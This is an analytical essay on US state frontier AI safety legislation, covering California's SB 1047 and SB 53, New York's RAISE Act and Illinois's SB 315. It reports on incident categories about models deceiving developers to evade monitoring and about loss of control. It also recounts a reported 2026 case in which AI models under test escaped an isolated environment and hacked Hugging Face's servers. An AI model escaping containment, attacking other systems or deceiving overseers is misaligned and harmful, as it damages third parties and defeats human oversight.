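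OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI instead and suggested that companies would leave California. Wiener called this a "tired argument", since the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians. Anthropic had objected to earlier language that let the state sue for negligence before any disaster occurred, but after the August amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

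### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a "false sense of security". The criticism fit the final text, because the main duties would not have applied to a dangerous model if it cost too little to train.

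He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duties did depend on the model rather than its use, but the safeguards were meant to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, and a developer did not have to prove that every routine use was harmless. Mowshowitz's *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* summarized most of the safeguards as requirements to have a policy, tell the state what it was and follow it.

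Newsom's call for a more adaptable law based on evidence was only partly fair. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to update the computing thresholds every year in light of scientific literature and technical developments. It also required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, whose work Newsom praised in the same veto message. But there was little evidence for starting at 10^26 operations. The Assembly staff had acknowledged that models of that size might be harmless and that smaller ones might one day be dangerous.

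In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had accused the bill of going both too far and not far enough. He also said the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was time to amend the bill. A governor can consistently want a law to cover some small models and exempt harmless uses of large ones, but such a bill would have needed a very different design. Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty or open-source models.

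Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said a state law might be justified if Congress did not act. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he had also recruited experts to help the state.

### What later drafters could reuse

SB 1047 gave later drafters a detailed text that committee staff, companies and critics had already examined. Drafters could reuse its requirement that developers publish a written safety protocol, with redactions allowed to protect trade secrets and public safety. The 72-hour incident reporting rule, annual audits, employee protections and CalCompute were also easy to separate from the rest of the bill. Drafters could also reuse the computing threshold and the definition of critical harm, though both needed revision.

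Wiener reused several of these parts in SB 53. Amendments to that bill in July 2025 added duties for the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents (Zeff, 2025, *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*). SB 53 left out the Board of Frontier Models, the duties on computing clusters and the penalties based on a model's computing cost. The determination before training was removed from SB 1047 itself in June 2024.

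Later bills also dropped the shutdown duty, which had caused a lot of controversy for how little it still required. Under the enrolled bill, a developer had to be able to stop training and to shut down the models and derivatives it controlled. The developer set its own conditions for a shutdown and had to consider whether one would disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could order a shutdown without going to court.

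A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually turn it off anyway, so the shutdown duty's main value would have been to make the company plan when and how to do so. The duty would not have helped with a stolen or escaped copy on someone else's computer. Cluster operators had a separate duty to be able to cut off the machines a customer was using, which might have stopped such a copy if it was running on a large rented cluster. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed that duty at the end of the session, and CalChamber called it a "kill switch" too.

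## California's SB 53, the law of 2025

Senator Scott Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, which began with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: protection for AI company employees who report serious dangers, and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. The bill did not yet require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, so the vote is not evidence that senators supported those requirements.

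Wiener added the transparency requirements in July. His office announced them on July 9 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which presented them as drawing on a report that Newsom had commissioned after his veto. The final report had come out on June 17, three weeks before the amended bill, though the drafters could have started from the working group's March draft. The timing was also good politically, because the US Senate had just rejected the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

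### The argument for "trust, but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had criticized SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group did not endorse any bill.

The group started from the fact that frontier AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do. It thought policymakers needed this information to make good rules, and that companies might not volunteer it. Its example was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it.

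The group also argued that disclosure was not enough, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this argument at length in its July analysis of SB 53. A company can disclose only what it knows, and its staff may have blind spots. Outside evaluators are more numerous and more varied, and the best have no commercial ties to the developer. The group expected companies to compete to be safer if outside evaluators checked their claims in public. Some commenters on the March draft replied that outside evaluation was immature, with no agreed standards and poor access to the models.

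SB 53 includes most of the recommendations in some form, but it does much more to require disclosure than to verify it.

| The group's advice | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose risks and how they reduce them | Published safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| Oversight should cover models used only inside a company | Confidential summaries of risk assessments go to the state |
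| Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to | Developers must report; members of the public may |
| Employees may need protection even when the danger they report is legal | Protection covers some serious dangers as well as violations |
| The state should be able to update its thresholds and change what they measure | The Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them |
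| Independent experts should assess risks | Companies describe how they use outside evaluators, but no audit is required |
| Thresholds based on a company's general size are usually a bad idea | The main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue |

The committee's staff proposed the revenue threshold in July in response to the group's doubts about relying on computing power alone, although the group had cautioned against this kind of test too. It did so because small companies can build risky models, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

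### What companies have to do

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its first and most important duty, which applies only to large frontier developers, is to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It also has to cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The state sets no standard for any of this, so a company can comply with the law by publishing a weak framework, as long as it follows that framework.

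SB 53 makes the voluntary promises in a company's framework binding but lets the company withdraw them. For example, if the framework promises outside testing before every release, the company breaks the law by skipping the test. It can first rewrite the framework to make outside testing optional, but it then has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The second duty is to publish a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can put all this in its system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with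 a new model.

Third, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
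- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit deception

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

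Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives to the Office in writing. They matter because a transparency report covers a model only once the developer releases it, and a developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before then.

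The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this provision.

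### What the Assembly added and then removed

On July 16 the Assembly committee proposed strengthening Wiener's July text of SB 53 with independent audits and specific penalties, and he accepted the amendments. By September 5 he had removed the audits and weakened much of the rest. The table compares the bill after the July amendments with the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed on September 11, shortly before Newsom signed it.

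| Provision | After the July amendments | September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated, knowing violation that created serious danger | $1 million |
| Penalty for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | Up to $1 million, depending on severity, with no grace period |
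| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Ability to shut a model down | Company must disclose whether it has it | No specific disclosure |
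| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |

The committee's staff described the lower maximum penalty as a concession to opponents, but the new penalties were not always more lenient. The July version reserved the $10 million penalty for repeat offenders, and the maximum for a first offense was already $1 million. The maximum for harmless paperwork errors rose a hundredfold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about this increase and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

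Narrowing the incident categories probably deprived the state of more information than the dropped audits would have provided before 2030. The July text would have required a company to report that a rival government had stolen its most dangerous model, but the enacted text lets the company wait until someone is hurt, when the report is much less useful. The state also lost its warning that a model had crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. That information may still reach the state in a transparency report or an internal-use summary, but not necessarily within 15 days.

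One change instead extended the bill to more companies. Under the July version, a company below the revenue threshold had no duties even if it trained a frontier model. The September version required the basic transparency report from every frontier developer and applied the incident rules and employee protections to all of them.

It is hard to establish who asked for each cut. The September analysis attributes them all to "opposition concerns" without linking any to a particular opponent. Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, reported that legislators worked with the governor's office and major companies. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that the law was weaker after tech industry lobbying. Together these are good evidence that companies influenced the final text, but they do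 not show who got the audits removed.

In their September letter, the trade groups thanked Wiener for reducing the detail required in safety frameworks and for letting companies summarize their risk assessments, so they had probably wanted both changes. They still objected to sending internal-use summaries to the state, and cited the working group's warning about disclosing vulnerabilities. But the passage they quoted was about publishing specific weaknesses before anyone could fix them, not sending a confidential summary to a state agency.

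The groups were probably not the source of the higher revenue threshold, since their letter did not ask for it. They argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The working group agreed with the business lobby on this point, but Wiener went against both.

There is better evidence about who added provisions to the bill. The July analysis prints the committee's amendments in full and gives reasons for many of them, so the committee's role in adding audits is much clearer than anything the three sponsoring organizations did.

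### Anthropic's proposal and the companies' reactions

Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework on July 7, 2025, two days before Wiener announced his amendments. Like SB 53, it would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each new model. Publishing such documents was already common practice, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

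The revenue threshold is much better evidence, because it is a documented case of a bill reusing a concept from a company's proposal. Wiener's text of July 8 had no revenue threshold. The committee's amendments eight days later set one at $100 million, and the staff noted that Anthropic had recently used that figure in its framework. The final threshold was $500 million. The July amendments also banned companies from lying about whether they followed their own safety protocols. Anthropic's proposal included this idea too, but the staff did not say where the committee got it.

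Anthropic endorsed the bill in a letter quoted in the September analysis. The company contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said the new bill would formalize what it and other leading companies already did. It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs. That risk is a good reason to turn voluntary practices into law. But a law that formalizes Anthropic's existing practices would require relatively little change from the company, so its support does not show that SB 53 would make a careful company any more careful.

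When Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta also commented favorably, according to Jacobs. OpenAI liked the prospect of aligning the law with federal rules. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services recognize federal standards at least as strict as the law's own. The Chamber of Progress, a tech lobbying group, warned that the law could drive startups out of California, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought it could help the largest companies consolidate their power. The $500 million threshold weakens both objections, since a startup below it has only light duties even if it trains a frontier model.

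Others thought the law did too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Yet his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely.

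### The first year in force

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor anonymized, combined information about incidents, but its first report is not due until January 1, 2027. The attorney general's first report on employee disclosures is due the same day, as are the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions.

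Attorney General Rob Bonta had planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His biggest AI case of 2026 arose from a July incident. OpenAI was testing models in an environment it thought was isolated, but they reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

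OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on July 21, but it isn't clear that SB 53 required it to tell the state. Nobody is known to have been hurt, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage was apparently far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The deception category might apply if the models hid their actions from OpenAI and so materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that this happened during an evaluation, and the state could reply that the evaluation was not designed to elicit deception. The July 2025 version of the bill would have made the question easier, because it covered loss of control that damaged property.

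Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. He sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he counted the hack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

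CBS, the Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press do not mention SB 53 in their reports on the suit, although the complaint itself may. Bonta might have preferred older laws because SB 53 does not require a company to test its models safely, only to follow its own framework and tell the truth about it. Its penalties are also limited, whereas Bonta wanted a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

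The suit also raises doubts about how well SB 53 informs the state. Bonta said that OpenAI's lack of transparency left the full extent of the problem unknown, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported his office's claim that the company had not answered its detailed questions. If he is right, the state's chief enforcer still lacked information he wanted about its most prominent AI company after more than ten months of mandatory disclosure. However, he said this while making a case against OpenAI, and companies send their incident reports to a different agency.

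Six days before the suit, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting the law into practice. It called SB 53 a "critical first step" and defended the law's basic approach of gathering evidence to inform later policy. But it said California needed to build up independent evaluation, make sure the government learned enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research. It treated some basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

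The contributors know the law unusually well, but they are not impartial judges of it. One writer, Cuéllar, had helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, an adviser, had dismissed the dangers SB 1047 targeted as science fiction and now works at OpenAI.

By then California had revived two of the ideas that Wiener gave up in 2025. Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In September 2026 he also signed two bills on independent audits. SB 813 sets up a framework for auditing AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and standards for their independence, according to CBS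 News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had chaired the Assembly committee when it added audits to SB 53.

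## New York's RAISE Act and its rewriting to match California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has had three quite different versions. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the first in March 2025, and it borrowed a lot from SB 1047. The legislature passed a shorter bill in June, which would have banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December after the legislature agreed to replace it. The replacement, which she signed in March 2026, consists mostly of California's SB 53.

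### Bores's drafts

Bores started work before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He wrote a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to "all of the major developers" for comment, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025), which relays an interview with Tech Brew. When he sent out a second draft in December, he knew about the veto and the arguments that had led to it.

MIT Technology Review saw a draft of the bill before Bores published it, and GovTech reprinted the magazine's article as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. The draft kept SB 1047's safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections. Bores said that some criticism of SB 1047 had been in good faith and that he had made many changes in response. He left out the Board of Frontier Models, the public computing cluster and the shutdown requirement. Omitting the shutdown requirement meant he did not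 have to argue about whether developers could switch off open-source models.

Despite these changes, Hugging Face, which had opposed SB 1047, said that regulation should focus on specific applications rather than broad categories of model. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that the draft dealt only with catastrophes and ignored harms such as worker surveillance.

Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) noted that the bill used the final SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. In a memo with the bill, Bores wrote that AI labs needed to have a safety plan, get a third party to review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. He called this "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect".

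The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Bores introduced it, capped penalties at 5% of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. SB 1047's rates were twice as high but applied to the cost of a single model.

The available evidence suggests that Bores was the main drafter. Most of it comes from Bores himself, but he gave specific dates, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports the same sequence of events. He also has a master's degree in machine learning and has worked at technology companies, so he was better equipped than most legislators to write such a bill. Some companies sent back detailed comments, though he did not say which.

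The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, listed itself, Encode, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 and could have told Bores a lot about it, but none of these accounts credits Encode with writing any part of his bill. The clearest outside source for the RAISE Act is SB 1047.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

The legislature passed the bill on June 12, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Bores wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that most Republicans and nearly every Democrat supported it. By then the bill no longer included the annual audits and employee protections, two of the four duties in his memo.

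AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text. The bill applied to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to:

- write and implement a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and send that version to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division
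- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

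The next clause, the most important in the bill, barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Suppose a company's tests showed that its new model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The company could add filters to block such requests and release the model if the remaining risk was reasonable. If users could easily get around the filters, the company could not release it.

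Under the bill's wording, an unreasonable risk triggered the ban whether or not the company's own tests found it, so a company could not have escaped the ban by testing badly. Transformer, however, described the ban as applying when those tests found such a risk. The ban also covered some internal use, because the bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of the model for purposes other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

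The bill did not define what made a risk unreasonable. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". Opponents thought the bill would hold developers responsible for things they could not control. A letter published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* compared this to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road.

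The comparison does not fit the bill as passed. If another person used a model to cause harm, the bill made the developer responsible only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Carmakers can already be liable for accidents on roughly similar grounds.

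Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court to order a company to stop. The new limits were higher than those in the March text for developers that had spent less than $200 million on computing, and lower for those that had spent more. Under the March text, a developer that had spent $2 billion could have owed $100 million for a first violation.

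### The fight over Hochul's signature

The best-documented spending against the bill came from the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found state records of the group's 2025 contracts for lobbying in New York, worth more than $250,000. One contract included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Nearly $60,000 of this went on Google ads about the RAISE Act, and people saw those ads more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to Hochul.

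NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, also asked for a veto. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill had no clear rationale, no concrete public benefit and no demonstrated urgency. Bores complained that some California venture capitalists had declined to comment on his drafts and then paid for a campaign to defeat the bill.

The bill's sponsors later claimed that opponents had spent "millions", which is far more than Transformer documented. They did not itemize the figure. It may include money from Leading the Future, a super PAC that had also joined the fight. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.)

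Labor groups, startups and investors supported the bill, and Transformer cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. On December 12, more than 150 parents urged Hochul to sign the bill, in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project helped organize. Transformer gave no figures for supporters' spending.

Bores argued that companies had broken the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that competition tempted them to take shortcuts. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, argued that the duties were feasible because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily accepted the European Union's code of practice for AI. This was a good answer to the claim that companies could not write safety protocols, but weaker evidence that they could operate under a ban on deploying dangerous models.

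### How California's text replaced New York's

Newsom had signed SB 53 in September, which gave Hochul a finished law to copy. She signed the RAISE Act on December 19 with a memorandum that criticized its broad obligations as lacking "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says her approval was conditional on the legislature passing them.

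Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, and finished passing it on March 11, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which relays a law firm's summary. Hochul signed it on March 27.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the article of law that the June bill had created and put a new one in its place under the same number and name. It replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", and "safety and security protocol" with "frontier AI framework". It also adopted California's four kinds of critical safety incident and its $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

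Hochul was open about this text reuse. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes her as saying that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework". A 2026 press release on the California State Senate's website also says that New York built on SB 53. This is true of the amended law but not of the June bill, which passed before Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53.

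The new article kept a few of the June bill's clauses almost word for word. A developer still has 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The law still covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and developers may still argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

The June bill was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after becoming law, and Hochul signed its replacement eight days later. On a literal reading, the June bill's ban on dangerous deployments was in force for just over a week. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

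The table compares the June bill with the amended law. Each row covers one subject.

| Lost | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published safety plan, reviewed every year | Published reasons for any material change to the plan |
| Reports of stolen weights or failed controls when nobody is hurt | Incident reports within 72 hours | Warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
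| Maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million | Higher maximum for repeat violations, now $3 million after $1 million for the first | Penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Attorney general's power under the act to seek court orders | Attorney general's power to sue for penalties | Oversight office that can make rules and charges developers for its costs |
| Test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Redactions for trade secrets and public safety | Regular summaries of risks from internal use |
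| Full duties for developers with little revenue but over $100 million in computing costs | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Basic duties for every frontier developer |

The narrower list of incidents matters almost as much as the loss of the ban. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that attackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its AI to carry out a large cyberattack with little human involvement. Bores told Tech Brew it was shocking that the company did not have to disclose this, and that the law should require disclosure. The enacted law probably would not require it, because a hacker's misuse of a model counts as an incident only if a catastrophic risk materializes or the attack fits one of the other three categories. The June bill covered unauthorized use of a model that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

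### A weakened bill or a common standard

The amended law gives the state much less power over a reckless company than the June bill would have. A large developer that finds its model is dangerous can still release the model as long as it follows its own framework and truthfully summarizes the risk. The maximum penalties are also 90% lower.

Hochul had some reason to call the bill vague, since companies could not know in advance how much risk was unreasonable. But courts decide what is reasonable in every negligence case, and she could have asked for criteria instead of removing the ban. The attorney general would have had difficulty proving an unreasonable risk before anything went wrong. The ban would probably have mainly made companies' lawyers more cautious before a release.

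The technology industry had long complained that different state laws would create an unworkable patchwork. The amended law largely addresses this complaint, because a developer can use essentially the same framework and transparency report in New York and California. The developer must still register in New York, pay fees and meet the state's faster deadline for reporting incidents. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, welcomed the amended law as a step toward clearer expectations for companies that operate across state lines.

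Harmonization is a good reason to copy California's definitions, but it doesn't fully explain why New York removed the ban. A company could have obeyed a ban in New York and still published one framework for both states. The best argument for removing the ban is that few companies would release a model everywhere in the country except New York, so one state's attorney general could have held up releases nationwide. People who worry about catastrophic risk may see that power as an advantage.

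The amended law is still somewhat stronger than California's. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors cited the dedicated office, the 72-hour deadline (California allows 15 days), and the $3 million penalty for repeat violations (California's maximum is $1 million). They also said the law expanded access to incident reports. This is true only for officials, because the law lets the office share the reports with other agencies but exempts them from public records requests.

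The sponsors also stressed that companies must describe their safety plans "in detail". This requirement is a small exception to Morrison Foerster's claim that the frameworks are identical, and it could give New York grounds to reject a vague plan. New York's office must also approve any schedule for sending internal-use summaries less often than every three months, while California lets the company choose its own reasonable schedule.

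Rulemaking may be the biggest difference from California's law. New York's office can adopt rules to implement the law and may consider new reporting requirements, such as requiring companies to submit information after an incident. This could recover some of what the state lost when the list of incidents shrank. The office is unlikely to bring back the ban, because it can only implement the existing law. If it makes rules often, companies could again complain of a patchwork of state rules.

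Matching California's law may not protect New York's from a federal challenge. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that both laws could be prime targets of President Trump's order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

### The campaign against Bores

The industry's campaign against Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, continued after the amendments. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. The group's funders included Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Its ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees.

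Bores was the only candidate the super PAC Leading the Future had opposed. Transformer thought the group was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, partly to warn other politicians. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, had worked for Fairshake.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores had 35%.

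The result is weak evidence that voters rejected AI regulation, or even that the ads worked. Super PACs that favored AI safety spent well over twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Lasher, who won, had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and at least $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had been Hochul's policy director, and Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* reports that she endorsed him. Lasher was also a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, and his name appears second on the list of Assembly members who introduced the June version, after that of Bores, the bill's main author.

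The campaign could still deter other legislators, since few of them could count on as much outside money as Bores had.

### Registration and the start date

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large frontier developers must register by the same day, through a portal that the state opened on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Some reports in September, including Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), incorrectly said that registration would be compulsory from November.

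A company registers by filing a disclosure statement with the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of at least 50%. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. They also pay a share of DIGIT's costs.

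Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The law gives DIGIT no test of a model's safety to apply before accepting a statement, so the requirement is not a safety license. The daily penalty for failing to file would total $365,000 over a full year, which is little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says DIGIT's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries of internal-use risks. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

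Hochul also launched a $55 million research center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the center will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. This could restore some outside scrutiny, though the amended law does not require audits of companies. Starting January 1, 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized information about incidents.

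In September 2026, Infobae reported that Hochul was considering additions to the law, including kill switches for advanced models that get out of control.

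## Illinois's SB 315 and the addition of annual audits

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of its text comes from California and New York. Unlike those states, Illinois also requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the law's transparency rules and their own safety frameworks.

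### Eight weeks from filing to signature

On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced the whole text of SB 315, a bill from January 2025, with her proposal, according to Digital Policy Alert. Legislators announced the new version on May 13 in a package of eight bills. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, Shaw Local reported, and the House approved it unanimously in the last week of May. Pritzker signed it on July 6, complaining that Congress and the president should have passed something similar. Having two enacted laws to copy from must have helped the bill move this quickly.

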